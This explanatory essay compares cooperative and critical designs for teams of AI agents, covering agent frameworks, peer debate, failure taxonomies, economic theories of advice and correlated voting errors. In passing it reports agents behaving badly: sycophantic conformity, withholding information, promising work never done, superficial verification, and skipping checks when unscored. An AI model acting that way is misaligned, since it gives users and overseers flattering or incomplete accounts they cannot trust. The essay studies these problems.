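# Cooperation versus critique in groups of AI agents

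## Cooperative agents, critical agents and the assumption under test

A multi-agent system is a set of AI agents that can each affect what the others do or know. An agent is a large language model combined with software that lets the model work on a task over several steps. A large language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent's steps as a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts with its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. This loop distinguishes an agent from a chatbot that answers once. An agent can, for example, run code, read the error message and try something else.

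Developers usually build such a system on a multi-agent framework, a software library that supplies the common parts: a channel for messages, a rule for which agent acts next, a condition for stopping, and a place for the prompt, the written instructions that give each agent its role. The agents are often copies of a single model that differ only in their prompts and the messages they have received. In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found from talks with companies that businesses still rarely used deliberately connected teams of agents. The main exception was coding tools, in which one agent often hands parts of a job to several worker agents at once.

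Most multi-agent designs set the agents up to help one another and settle on a joint result. Others give at least one agent a critical role, such as looking for errors, arguing for another answer or rejecting work that falls short. Which approach produces better decisions varies with the model and the task, so it has to be tested.

### One task, two teams

Suppose a user wants a small program that splits a restaurant bill evenly among the diners, to the cent. A cooperative team might have three agents, each instructed to help the others deliver the program. A planner breaks the request into steps: read the total, divide it by the number of diners, round to two decimals, and print each share. A coder turns the plan into code. A third agent writes a short guide for the user, and the planner confirms that the code follows the plan. The team finishes quickly, but for a bill of $100 and three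 diners, the program prints $33.33 three times, which is a cent short. The mistake was in the plan, which the later agents followed without questioning it.

The group could also include a reviewer, an agent that checks another agent's work for errors. Its prompt contains the user's original request and an instruction to look for bills that the program splits incorrectly. The reviewer runs the program on a $100 bill for three diners, finds that the shares add up to $99.99, and sends the code back with that example. The coder changes the program so that the first diner pays the leftover cent. The reviewer runs the program again and accepts it.

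The review requires extra model calls and makes the user wait longer. It could also have made the code worse. A careless reviewer might see shares of $33.34, $33.33 and $33.33 and object that the user asked for an even split, and a coder that accepts every objection would then go back to the version that loses a cent.

### Four meanings of "aligned"

People may mean any of four things when they call agents "aligned with each other", and they often switch between these meanings when arguing about cooperation.

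Agents share a goal when they are all rewarded for, or instructed to pursue, the same outcome, and they agree when they hold or state the same answer. Agents can easily share a goal and still disagree. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) asked two copies of one OpenAI chat model how many gems were in a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. Although the copies had the same instructions and aim, one answered 225 and the other 595, which is correct. Agents can also agree without sharing a goal. For example, two rival bidders may agree on what a painting is worth.

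An agreeable agent tends to go along with whatever the other party has just proposed. One likely source of this tendency is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chat models. People mark which of a model's answers they prefer, and developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the first so that its answers score well. Raters may prefer answers that please them, in which case the training rewards pleasing them as well as being right. Reid and colleagues link this kind of training to sycophancy, which is agreeing with another party at the expense of accuracy. In a group, the same tendency can appear as conformity, where an agent changes its answer toward the group's because the group holds it.

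Finally, value alignment means that a model conforms to what people want of it. *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) describes AI alignment as a field that aims to keep AI systems to the goals, interests and values their designers intended. Value alignment is between a model and people, so it applies even to an agent working alone and implies nothing about whether two agents will get along. An agent that keeps its correct answer under pressure from five others is disagreeable, but it may be serving its users well.

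### The assumption as a chain of premises

The belief that agents aligned with each other decide better sounds like one claim. It is closer to four, each leaning on the one before:

1. Agents with a shared goal tell each other what they know.
2. Discussion among them moves their answers toward the truth.
3. Agreement at the end is therefore a sign that the answer is correct.
4. Criticism costs more than it catches, so a team that already cooperates well has little use for it.

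Designers rarely write down this chain of assumptions, which is a reconstruction of what a purely cooperative design has to take for granted. Each assumption can fail independently. An agent may have the right goal and still leave out a fact because nothing in its prompt indicates that another agent needs it. Discussion may favour the answer with the best argument, or simply the answer that most agents already hold. Agreement is evidence of correctness only to the extent that the agents could have made different mistakes. Reid and colleagues note that multi-agent systems often treat agreement as a sign of correctness by design, and that this reasoning weakens when the agents share a base model and therefore its blind spots.

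The claim about criticism is different in kind because it depends on whether the errors that review removes outweigh the extra calls, the delay and the correct answers that bad objections overturn. The balance may differ between weak and strong models, or between arithmetic and contract law.

### What the early frameworks built

The frameworks that later designs followed appeared in 2023 and ran on models such as OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which were far weaker than those of late 2026. These frameworks are useful mainly as a record of what their designers thought a team of agents needed.

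Cooperation is most explicit in CAMEL. One agent plays a user who gives instructions one at a time, and the other plays an assistant who carries them out; in the main example, a stock trader directs a Python programmer in building a trading bot. Both prompts contain the sentence "We share a common interest in collaborating to successfully complete a task." They leave little room for objections. The assistant may decline an instruction for physical, moral or legal reasons, or because it lacks the ability, but the prompt does not list a mistaken instruction as a reason to decline. The user agent must give instructions and not ask questions. Li and colleagues did offer an optional critic, either a person or an agent, which chooses among proposals or comments on them.

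Most of the faults they ran into were failures to cooperate. The assistant started giving orders, repeated its instructions back, or promised work it never did, and some pairs endlessly exchanged thanks and goodbyes. Human judges still preferred the pair's solution in 76.3% of 453 comparisons on 100 general tasks, and a single answer from GPT-3.5-turbo in 10.4%. The rest were draws. These results support cooperation less strongly than they appear to, because the pair could exchange up to 40 messages and GPT-4, a stronger model, then summarised the result, while the lone model had one attempt and no help from GPT-4.

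*AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) presents a framework from Microsoft Research and university partners. It also describes a set of cooperating agents as the intuitive way to get more out of agents, but it includes critique and validation in what those agents exchange. One application answers questions about a supply chain, such as what would happen if a company stopped shipping from one supplier to one coffee roastery. An agent named Commander receives the question, a Writer produces code to answer it, and a Safeguard checks whether the code is safe to run. If the Safeguard flags the code as unsafe, the Commander returns it to the Writer.

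Wu and colleagues compared this team with one agent that both wrote and checked the code, on 100 tasks, half of them unsafe. They scored detection by the F1 measure, which combines the share of flagged programs that were unsafe with the share of unsafe programs that the system flagged. The separate checker improved that score by 8% with GPT-4 and by 35% with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. A critic also appears in a later teaching example, the sample AutoGen group chat in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), alongside a planner, a coder and a stand-in for the user.

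*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) imitates a software company with an assembly line of agents. A product manager turns the request into a requirements document, an architect designs the system, a project manager hands out tasks, an engineer writes the code, and a quality assurance engineer writes tests for it. The agents communicate through documents and diagrams in a fixed format, since free conversation tends to lose or distort information as it passes along. In the first versions, the reviewing step missed errors because the reviewing model made things up. Hong, Zhuge and colleagues replaced its opinion with a check that didn't depend on one, having the engineer agent run its code against tests and repair it, with up to three retries. This raised the success rate on a benchmark of short Python problems by 5.4 percentage points.

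ChatDev also simulates a software company, but through dialogue. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) describe its roles as chief executive, chief technology officer, programmer, reviewer and tester. The work passes through design, coding and testing, and two agents discuss each subtask until they consider it done. During testing, the reviewer reads the code and the tester runs it.

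The early designers did provide for criticism. Three of the four frameworks put a checker into a working pipeline, and the fourth offered one as an option. Cooperation was the default only in the sense that the checker shared the other agents' goal and mostly examined the code rather than the plan behind it, so it could miss an error like the lost cent. Later designs, such as the "team of rivals" of Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, keep the common goal but give the agents opposing incentives.

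### The peer debate protocol

Unlike the frameworks above, which divide a job among different roles, peer debate gives every agent the same job and relies on discussion to improve the answer. Du and colleagues called their version "multiagent debate", though it assigns no agent to oppose the others.

Each agent first answers the question alone. The software then adds the other agents' answers and reasoning to each agent's prompt and asks it to update its own answer, using theirs as additional information. This exchange repeats for a fixed number of rounds. The answers usually converge. If they do not, a vote over the last answers can decide the result.

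The treasure chest problem illustrates the procedure. In the second round, the agent that had counted 225 gems corrected the number of rubies but made a mistake with the emeralds and got 560. In the third, it wrote that it agreed with the answer of 595 but gave no calculation, so we can't tell from the transcript whether it was persuaded or merely deferred.

Du and colleagues ran most of their tests with three copies of GPT-3.5-turbo debating for two rounds. They compared debate with one agent working alone and with a majority vote, in which several agents answer separately and the most common answer wins.

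| Task | One agent | Majority vote | Peer debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, 100 problems | 67.0% | 69.0% | 81.8% |
| Grade-school mathematics, 100 problems | 77.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |

The gain in arithmetic is large. In grade-school mathematics, the four-point difference between debate and voting is within the margins of error, and debate needed at least twice as many model calls as a vote among the same three agents. Unlike a vote, though, debate can produce a correct answer that no agent gave at first. In one problem about an interrupted download, OpenAI's ChatGPT answered 120 minutes and Google's Bard answered 100, but after reading Bard's answer ChatGPT reached the correct answer of 160.

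In the same experiments, groups sometimes converged on a wrong answer and then affirmed it with confidence. The agents were also rather "agreeable", which Du and colleagues thought might come from instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback. When they changed the prompts to make each agent more stubborn about its own solution, the debates took longer and the final answers improved.

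### How teams of agents break down

Much of the case for better cooperation comes from studying teams that failed. Cemri and colleagues collected over 1,600 traces, complete logs of what the agents wrote and did, from seven frameworks running on models from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families. Human experts read 150 traces and identified 14 failure modes, which make up the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). The experts' labels agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then labelled the full collection.

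| Group | Share of failures | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Agents disobey the task description or their role, repeat steps, lose the conversation history, or do not recognise when to stop |
| Coordination between agents | 32.3% | Agents restart the conversation, fail to ask for clarification, drift off the task, withhold information, ignore each other's input, or act against their own stated reasoning |
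| Verification | 23.5% | The team stops too early, checks nothing or only part of the result, or checks it wrongly |

The group of coordination failures is officially called "inter-agent misalignment", which has nothing to do with value alignment. It makes up nearly a third of the failures, and several of its modes are failures to cooperate, in which an agent withheld useful information or ignored useful information it received. Making such a team more adversarial would not obviously fix these problems.

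Reid and colleagues give another example of this. A contractor asks a company's chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in a sentence that leaves out the departure city. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive from head office and books business class from the wrong airport. Reid and colleagues propose using a form with fixed fields instead. An empty departure field would then make the booking agent stop and ask, without the need for a critic.

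Cemri and colleagues found that multi-agent frameworks with an explicit verifier tended to do better, but that the verifiers often checked the work only superficially. For example, a chess program written by ChatDev passed review because the code compiled, even though the program did not follow the rules of chess.

The three percentages cannot show which investment would help more. They measure where failures arose, but a competent reviewer might later catch a mistake in the system design group, such as a misread task. The percentages also don't show that a team was the right choice. Cemri and colleagues took up the subject because multi-agent systems often had only minimal gains over single agents on popular benchmarks.

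*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a larger and more recent collection, sorts 3,211 failed runs under 26 labels. Sycophancy, stubborn refusal to revise and poor sharing of information are among the rarest. If the labels are accurate, none of these problems explains many of the failures. But annotators can only label what they can see in the log. When an agent gives up a correct answer with a polite "I agree", they can easily miss it unless they compare the agent's answers from round to round. This kind of loss occurred in a forecasting run in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), where a correct minority view disappeared during peer critique.

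## Why shared goals should help, and why opposition can produce better information

Since the early 1980s, economists have built mathematical models of when one party will share what it knows with another, and when it will make the effort to gather information in the first place. These models describe idealised people who calculate their own interests correctly. They are useful to designers of AI teams because each result comes with conditions, and designers can check whether their agents meet them.

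### Closer preferences let more information through

The best-known argument for shared goals comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), which studies a sender who has information and a receiver who must decide how to act on what the sender says. The receiver's choice affects them both, but they may want different outcomes. The sender can say anything without penalty, and the receiver can't check whether it's true.

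Suppose a department head knows how much money a project needs, somewhere between 0 and 1 million, with every amount equally likely. The finance director wants to grant exactly that amount, and the head wants 0.1 million more. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the grant and the amount they want. If the director believed exact figures, the head would add 0.1 to every one of them. The director would expect this and so couldn't trust exact figures, but could trust a vaguer message. The head reports "low" for needs below 0.3 and "high" for needs above it, and the director grants 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. A head who needs exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both grants. Heads who need less prefer the low grant and heads who need more prefer the high one, so no head gains by lying.

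This arrangement is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. Crawford and Sobel proved that honest communication between parties with different preferences always takes this form, in which the sender divides the possible values into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the true one. In the budget example, the maximum number of intervals is the largest whole number N for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, where b is the gap between what the two want. A gap of 0.1 allows up to two intervals, and a gap of 0.02 allows up to five. Once the gap reaches 0.25, the head's messages carry no information.

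The receiver therefore does better as preferences become more similar, but only if some further mathematical assumptions hold and both sides settle on the equilibrium with the most intervals. There is always another equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message and the sender has no reason to make them informative, even if the two want exactly the same thing. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof that the interval equilibria exist and gave a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

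*Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* found in laboratory experiments that senders' messages were more informative, and receivers relied on them more, than the theory predicts even in its most informative equilibrium. Conflicting preferences may therefore block less information in practice than in the model.

### A common goal makes the best plan stable

Suppose the members of a group have different information but all receive the same payoff from their joint decision. A joint plan specifies what each member does given what they know. Any plan with the highest expected payoff is an equilibrium, because if one member could gain by departing from it, everyone would gain, and the plan would not have been the best.

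*Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation by Rational Agents* (McLennan, 1998) applied this property to voting. Jury theorems state conditions under which a group with common preferences decides better, on average, than any one member would. Earlier ones assumed that each person votes for what their own information suggests, but rational voters don't always do that, even when they all want the same outcome.

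Three reviewers might have to decide whether to approve a project that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each makes an independent assessment that is right 70% of the time, and approval requires all three votes. If they all vote according to their own assessments, the group is right about 66% of the time, which is worse than one reviewer deciding alone. A reviewer's vote matters only when the other two have voted to approve. If those two followed their assessments, the project is 70% likely to be good even when the third assessment is unfavourable, so the third reviewer should approve anyway. If one reviewer always approves and the other two follow their assessments, the group is right 70% of the time. No plan does better under this rule, so no reviewer can improve the result by changing only their own vote.

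McLennan's argument shows that a good plan is stable, but not that the group will find one. A shared goal makes coordination possible, but someone still has to coordinate the group. For example, if all three reviewers always reject, no single reviewer can change the outcome, so this is also an equilibrium, even though the group is right only half the time.

Members must also share the full payoff, including the effort of investigating. When each member bears the effort of its own investigation but everyone shares the benefit, they have a common goal for the decision but not for the work behind it. The economic case for opposition starts from this gap.

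### The same goal and a different opinion

A manager will approve a project unless someone shows her that it is bad. Approving a bad project costs 10. Her adviser cares about that loss as much as she does, and he can run a conclusive test that costs him 2.

An adviser who thinks the project is bad with probability 0.1 expects the test to save 0.1 × 10 = 1. That is less than the test's cost of 2, so he doesn't run it. An adviser who puts the probability at 0.4 expects the test to save 4, so he runs it. The test is worth running only if the adviser's probability is above 0.2. The two advisers want the same outcome and have the same skill, but only the more doubtful one investigates.

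Whether the test is worth running depends on which adviser is right. If the probability is 0.1, the test prevents an average loss of 1 but takes effort worth 2, so the doubtful adviser wastes effort overall. The manager still gains, because the adviser does the work. If the probability is 0.4, the confident adviser gives up a net benefit of 2 by not running the test.

In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) analysed a more general version, in which evidence can be inconclusive and the adviser can withhold it but not falsify it. He chooses how hard to look, and more effort gives him a better chance of finding a piece of evidence. The decision maker can't see his effort or what he found, and she can't pay him according to either. Each knows the other's opinion, and they agree to disagree.

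Suppose the two must set a delivery date. The manager expects the project to finish on time, and the adviser expects it to finish two weeks late. Each person's loss is the square of the error in weeks. A piece of evidence and each person's initial opinion are equally reliable, with a standard deviation of one week, so each person moves halfway toward the date the evidence indicates.

If any evidence the adviser finds would become public, he has two reasons to look for it. First, evidence reduces his uncertainty about the finishing date, which lowers his expected loss by 0.5 in this example. An adviser who agreed with the manager would gain this too. Second, evidence narrows the disagreement from two weeks to one. He expects this to reduce his loss by another 2² − 1² = 3, because he believes the evidence will move the manager toward the date he thinks is right. His total gain is 3.5, seven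 times that of the like-minded adviser. Che and Kartik call the second incentive the persuasion motive.

When the adviser can keep evidence private, the same disagreement gives him a reason to conceal some of it. Suppose he finds evidence that points to finishing one week early. Averaging it with his own opinion, he expects to finish half a week late. If he showed the manager the evidence, she would plan for half a week early. If she would otherwise plan for an on-time finish, he prefers to say nothing, because that plan is closer to his own estimate.

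The manager can work this out too, so she treats silence as a hint that he is hiding evidence of an early finish. If she thinks his search succeeds half the time, then in the model she responds to silence by planning for a finish about 0.2 weeks early, which moves her further from his view. Che and Kartik call this response the prejudicial effect, and it gives him another reason to find evidence he is willing to show.

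If the adviser's effort were fixed, the manager would do best with someone who shared her opinion, because that person would hide nothing. Che and Kartik proved that when the adviser chooses his effort, some difference of opinion is better for her than none. A slight disagreement causes very little concealment, and she gains more from the added effort than she loses from the concealment. They did not show that a larger disagreement is always better. When the evidence is conclusive, as in the project test, the adviser has no reason to conceal anything, because the two agree on what to do once they know the truth.

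In *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, Pei (2015) uses Crawford and Sobel's setting but makes the sender pay for her information. If she can choose to learn less, she passes on everything she learns, because she has no reason to pay for details she will withhold. Concealment is therefore a bigger danger when evidence comes as an indivisible whole, as in Che and Kartik's model, than when an investigator can choose how much to learn.

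Che and Kartik also found that wanting something different doesn't motivate an adviser in the same way as believing something different, which matters for anyone who wants to add a critic. An adviser who prefers late dates whatever the facts doesn't expect evidence to persuade the manager, so if evidence is public, his preference gives him no extra reason to look for it. If evidence is private, he searches somewhat harder to avoid the manager's suspicion, but he also conceals more. In one numerical example, a small difference in preferences left the decision maker worse off, and only a large one could make her better off.

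The other finding is that giving the adviser the final decision can make him work less, because he can then act on his opinion without needing evidence to persuade anyone. In the version where both people can investigate and everything they learn is public, the decision maker is always better off keeping the decision.

### Two advocates instead of one neutral investigator

Courts don't ask one lawyer to find the arguments for both sides. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) proposes an explanation based on how an organisation can pay people who look for evidence. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates their model and then extends it.

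A decision maker can choose option A, option B or the status quo. There may be a good reason for A and, independently, a good reason for B. If she has a reason for only one of them, she chooses that option, and if she has both or neither, she keeps the status quo. Searching for either reason takes an agent effort K and succeeds with probability x. The decision maker can't verify how hard an agent searched or write a contract that pays for evidence, so an agent's pay can depend only on her decision.

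Suppose x = 0.4 and one neutral agent receives a bonus if the decision moves away from the status quo. If he searches one side, he earns the bonus with probability 0.4. Searching both sides raises this only to 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, because two successful searches cancel out and leave the status quo in place. Each search costs him K, and the second adds only 0.08 to his chances, so the bonus must be at least 12.5K to make it worthwhile. His average pay is then 6K for work that costs him 2K. If a search succeeds at least half the time, the second search doesn't improve his chances, and no bonus of this kind will get him to search both sides.

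Now the decision maker hires two advocates and pays each only if their side wins. Each has a 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 chance of being paid, so a bonus of about 4.2K is enough to make the search worthwhile. Each advocate earns K on average, or 2K in total, which equals the cost of their work. The decision maker gets both searches for a third of what the neutral agent would charge.

The advantage comes from the restriction on pay. If the decision maker could pay K/x for each piece of evidence, the neutral agent would search both sides at an average cost of 2K, and she wouldn't need advocates. The agents in this model can't forge or conceal evidence, so it leaves out the danger that Che and Kartik's decision maker faces.

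Beniers and colleagues added time to the model. If one advocate finds proof early, the best the other can still achieve is the status quo. To keep that second advocate searching, the decision maker has to pay for the status quo too, so she sometimes pays advocates who did nothing. She can avoid this by having one side investigate first and then setting the other side's bonus based on what the first side found. Many European governments prepare their budgets in this order, with ministries arguing for more spending before the finance ministry argues for cuts. This slows the decision, or produces less evidence if time is short.

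Some laboratory evidence suggests that people respond to such incentives. In *Information Gatekeepers*, Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey studied two adversaries who could each pay for public evidence to influence a decision maker. In their theory, when evidence becomes more expensive for one adversary, that person collects less and the other collects more. The participants behaved much as predicted and made mistakes about 15% of the time. Opposing sides with unequal means may therefore give a decision maker lopsided evidence.

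### Why subordinates repeat the boss's view

Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) starts with another problem of pay. A firm wants a worker to put effort into finding something out, such as the best setting for a machine, but nobody will ever learn the true answer. The boss has a rough estimate of her own and can judge the worker only by how close his answer is to hers (*Why Yes Men*, Overcoming Bias blog).

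Rewarding a worker for matching his boss's estimate encourages effort, since a careful worker is more likely to come close to another honest estimate of the same quantity. It also encourages him to guess what the boss thinks. If he measures 10 and has heard that she favours 6, the report most likely to match her estimate is somewhere in between. His report then mixes his measurement with her own opinion, and if she treats it as independent confirmation, she becomes too confident.

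In Prendergast's model, the firm has to trade effort against honesty. It may do better to drop incentive pay, so that the worker has less reason to work hard but no reason to distort his report. The pressure to conform also tends to make decision-making more centralised.

Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, disputed the trade-off between effort and honesty. They showed that a well-designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can get the worker both to make an effort and to report truthfully. This suggests that yes-men result from badly chosen rewards, and that an organisation may be able to avoid them without giving up effort.

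### Do language models meet the conditions?

In the arguments for opposition, agents have a reason to avoid effort, and the decision maker can't observe how much effort they make. The developer or the user pays for a language model's computation, not the model itself. But training can give the model a similar reason to avoid effort, for example when the developer rewards short answers. The model may then learn to skip checks that rarely affect its score, and it will keep skipping them after training, when nobody is scoring it. The superficial checking that Cemri and colleagues found in verifiers could come from such training or from a vague instruction.

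Unlike Che and Kartik's manager, developers can also read the log of everything an agent did. In the project example, a developer could instruct the agent to run the test every time, check that it had done so, and ignore its opinion of the project. Opposition is more useful when it is hard to tell from the log whether an agent worked carefully. For example, an agent that reads a contract for unusual risks might open every page and still miss the important clause.

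An agent can conceal information strategically only if it prefers a different decision and anticipates how others will react to what it reveals. Copies of a model with the same instructions and no separate rewards have no obvious reason to hide anything from each other. The company chatbot in Reid and colleagues' example had nothing to gain by leaving out the departure city. Making the agents' preferences more similar would not have helped, because Crawford and Sobel's result concerns information that the sender has a reason to distort. However, training can create such a reason, since a model rewarded for convincing a judge can gain by leaving out the weak points of its case. That risk matters for judged debate, although the main theoretical argument for debate is based on computational complexity, not rewards.

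It is also unclear what changes when a prompt tells an agent to be critical. Che and Kartik's doubtful adviser investigates because he believes the project may be bad, whereas an agent told to dissent may object without believing this. In their model, such an agent resembles an adviser with a different preference more than one with a different opinion, and differences in preference motivated effort less reliably. Two copies of one AI model, given the same evidence, also start with much the same opinion. Models from different developers, or copies that have seen different evidence, are more likely to disagree because their estimates differ.

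Dewatripont and Tirole's result has a similar limit because it depends on pay. A prompt can give two agents opposing briefs, but it can't pay them for opposing outcomes, and an unpaid neutral agent doesn't lose a bonus when its findings cancel out. Dividing the labour may still help, because an agent told to look only for faults can spend all its time looking for them. The separate safety checker in Wu and colleagues' supply chain system detected unsafe code better than a single agent with both jobs, even though it shared the team's goal and received no reward for objecting.

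A developer can test whether a role changes more than an agent's style. The developer would give one copy of a model a neutral prompt and another a critical prompt, with the same evidence and computing budget. The role has changed the investigation if the critical copy runs tests that the neutral copy omits and finds more real faults, but only the tone if it runs the same tests and writes harsher comments.

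Prendergast's model carries over most directly to language models, because reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on the subjective judgments of raters who often can't verify the answer. A language model can pick up hints of a rater's beliefs from the prompt, just as the worker in Prendergast's model hears what his boss thinks, and learn to lean toward them. The parallel is weaker in programming and mathematics, where developers can reward a model for passing a test or reaching a known answer. An agent that has learned to lean toward a rater's beliefs may treat a lead agent's draft as another hint about which answer will please. A simple precaution is to collect each agent's own answer before showing it the draft.

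## Voting without discussion, and why errors must differ

In a majority vote, agents don't read each other's work, so none can persuade or mislead another. Any gain over a single agent comes from counting votes alone, and discussion is worth adding only if it increases that gain.

### The jury calculation

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basic argument for voting in 1785. Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability 0.6, and their errors are independent, so one agent's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is right if at least three agents are. The probability that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.346, because there are ten ways to choose the three. It is 0.259 for exactly four and 0.078 for all five. These add up to 0.683, so the vote is right about 8 percentage points more often than one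 agent. With 101 such agents, it would be right about 98% of the time.

The same calculation shows that a vote can be less accurate than a single agent. If each agent is right with probability 0.4, a vote among five is right with probability 0.317, and adding more agents lowers that probability further.

When a question has many possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes. If each agent is right 40% of the time and its mistakes are spread evenly over six other answers, a large vote will almost certainly be right. If each agent instead gives the same wrong answer 45% of the time, the vote will almost certainly choose that answer. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that the accuracy of voting over repeated samples from one model therefore approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct,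 since voting removes only its occasional errors.

### What shared errors cost

Now suppose that on half of the questions, all five agents rely on the same source, which is right 60% of the time. On the other half they judge independently, as before. Each agent is still right 60% of the time, but on the first half of the questions all five votes are the same. The majority is right with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.683 = 0.641, so half of the gain from voting is lost. Adding more agents improves accuracy only on the questions they judge independently, so even with an unlimited number of agents, the vote would be right only 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 80% of the time.

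In this example the correlation between any two agents' errors is 0.5. A correlation of 0 means the errors are independent, and 1 means the agents are always right or wrong together. Statisticians often convert the correlation into an effective number of votes, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of agents and ρ is the average correlation. Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes, and adding more agents at the same correlation never raises that number above 2. The formula is based on how much the share of correct votes fluctuates. It shows how redundant the votes are, but doesn't by itself predict accuracy.

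Differences between errors matter in the same way when agents estimate a number. Suppose the truth is 10 and two agents estimate 8 and 14. Their average is 11, which has a squared error of 1. The agents' own squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. Each estimate is 3 away from the group's average, so the variance of the estimates is 9. The squared error of the average always equals the average squared error minus the variance of the estimates, which here is 10 − 9 = 1.

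If the agents had estimated 12 and 14 instead, their individual errors would be the same size, but both estimates would be too high. The average would be 13, with a squared error of 9, which is the agents' average squared error of 10 minus the variance of 1. The squared error of the average can't exceed the agents' average squared error, but here it is more than twice the better agent's, which is 4. More variety can also make the group less accurate. Changing the 14 in the first example to 20 raises the variance from 9 to 36, but it raises the average squared error from 10 to 52, so the group's squared error grows from 1 to 16.

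### How often different models make the same mistake

Developers often hope that models from different companies will make different errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on a Stanford leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

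Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more of their errors. So did more accurate models, even when their developers and architectures differed. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a plausible wrong option can mislead anyone with partial knowledge of the subject. Whatever the cause, wrong votes for the same option can form a majority.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much correlated errors weaken a vote. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items. Kohli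 estimated that independent errors would have raised this to about 94%, even allowing for some items being harder than others. When all nine models gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

The best single model scored 71.8% on this test and beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two similar tests, but a developer needs labelled examples to find out which model is best. The nine models averaged 67.5% on the first test, so voting gained about 4.5 points over picking one at random. Many items were ambiguous, and models that depart from the human majority together may share a defensible reading. Ambiguity explains only part of the redundancy, because nine votes were still worth only 2.7 independent ones on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

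Mixing models from different developers added little independence. The correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different ones. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli asked the models to reason step by step, the average correlation rose to 0.46.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model alone scored 90.5%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is little evidence of how well a better method could do, because 15 random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer almost 99% of the time.

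A mixed group can also lose accuracy because its members differ in ability. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and two others 70%, with independent errors. Their majority is right 86.8% of the time, so the best model would do better alone. If the two weaker models were right 80% of the time, the majority would be right 92.8% of the time. A team with one clear expert may do better to follow the expert than to vote.

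A developer can test candidate models on the same labelled questions and choose accurate ones that make their errors on different questions. If Kohli's nine models had an average correlation of 0.20 instead of 0.39, they would be equivalent to 3.5 independent votes. The same measurements can help the developer decide how many votes to require. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a model of shared errors to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks, and uses it to set that threshold when wrongly accepting something is more or less harmful than wrongly rejecting it.

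### Does debate add anything to the vote?

Peer debate usually ends in a vote, so a debating group can outperform one agent even if the debate itself didn't help. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of voting from that of debate by also counting the votes before the agents read each other's answers. They ran five copies of a model on seven benchmarks: arithmetic, grade-school mathematics, professional medicine, formal logic, commonsense questions, choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, and picking the more helpful or harmless of two responses. In some debates every agent read all the others' answers, in some each agent read only some of them, and in the rest a central agent merged the answers. Each kind of debate ran for two, three or five rounds.

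| Average over seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best peer debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Majority vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The vote took five model calls per question, while the best debates took 15. Longer debates did worse. When every Qwen agent read every other agent's responses, the average fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five.

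With Qwen, the vote's lead on average came from the two mathematics benchmarks. The vote scored 99% in arithmetic and 94% in grade-school mathematics, while the debate with the best overall average scored 76% and 89%. On the other five benchmarks, that debate was ahead by 1.3 points on average. With Llama, the vote beat the best debate on six of the seven benchmarks.
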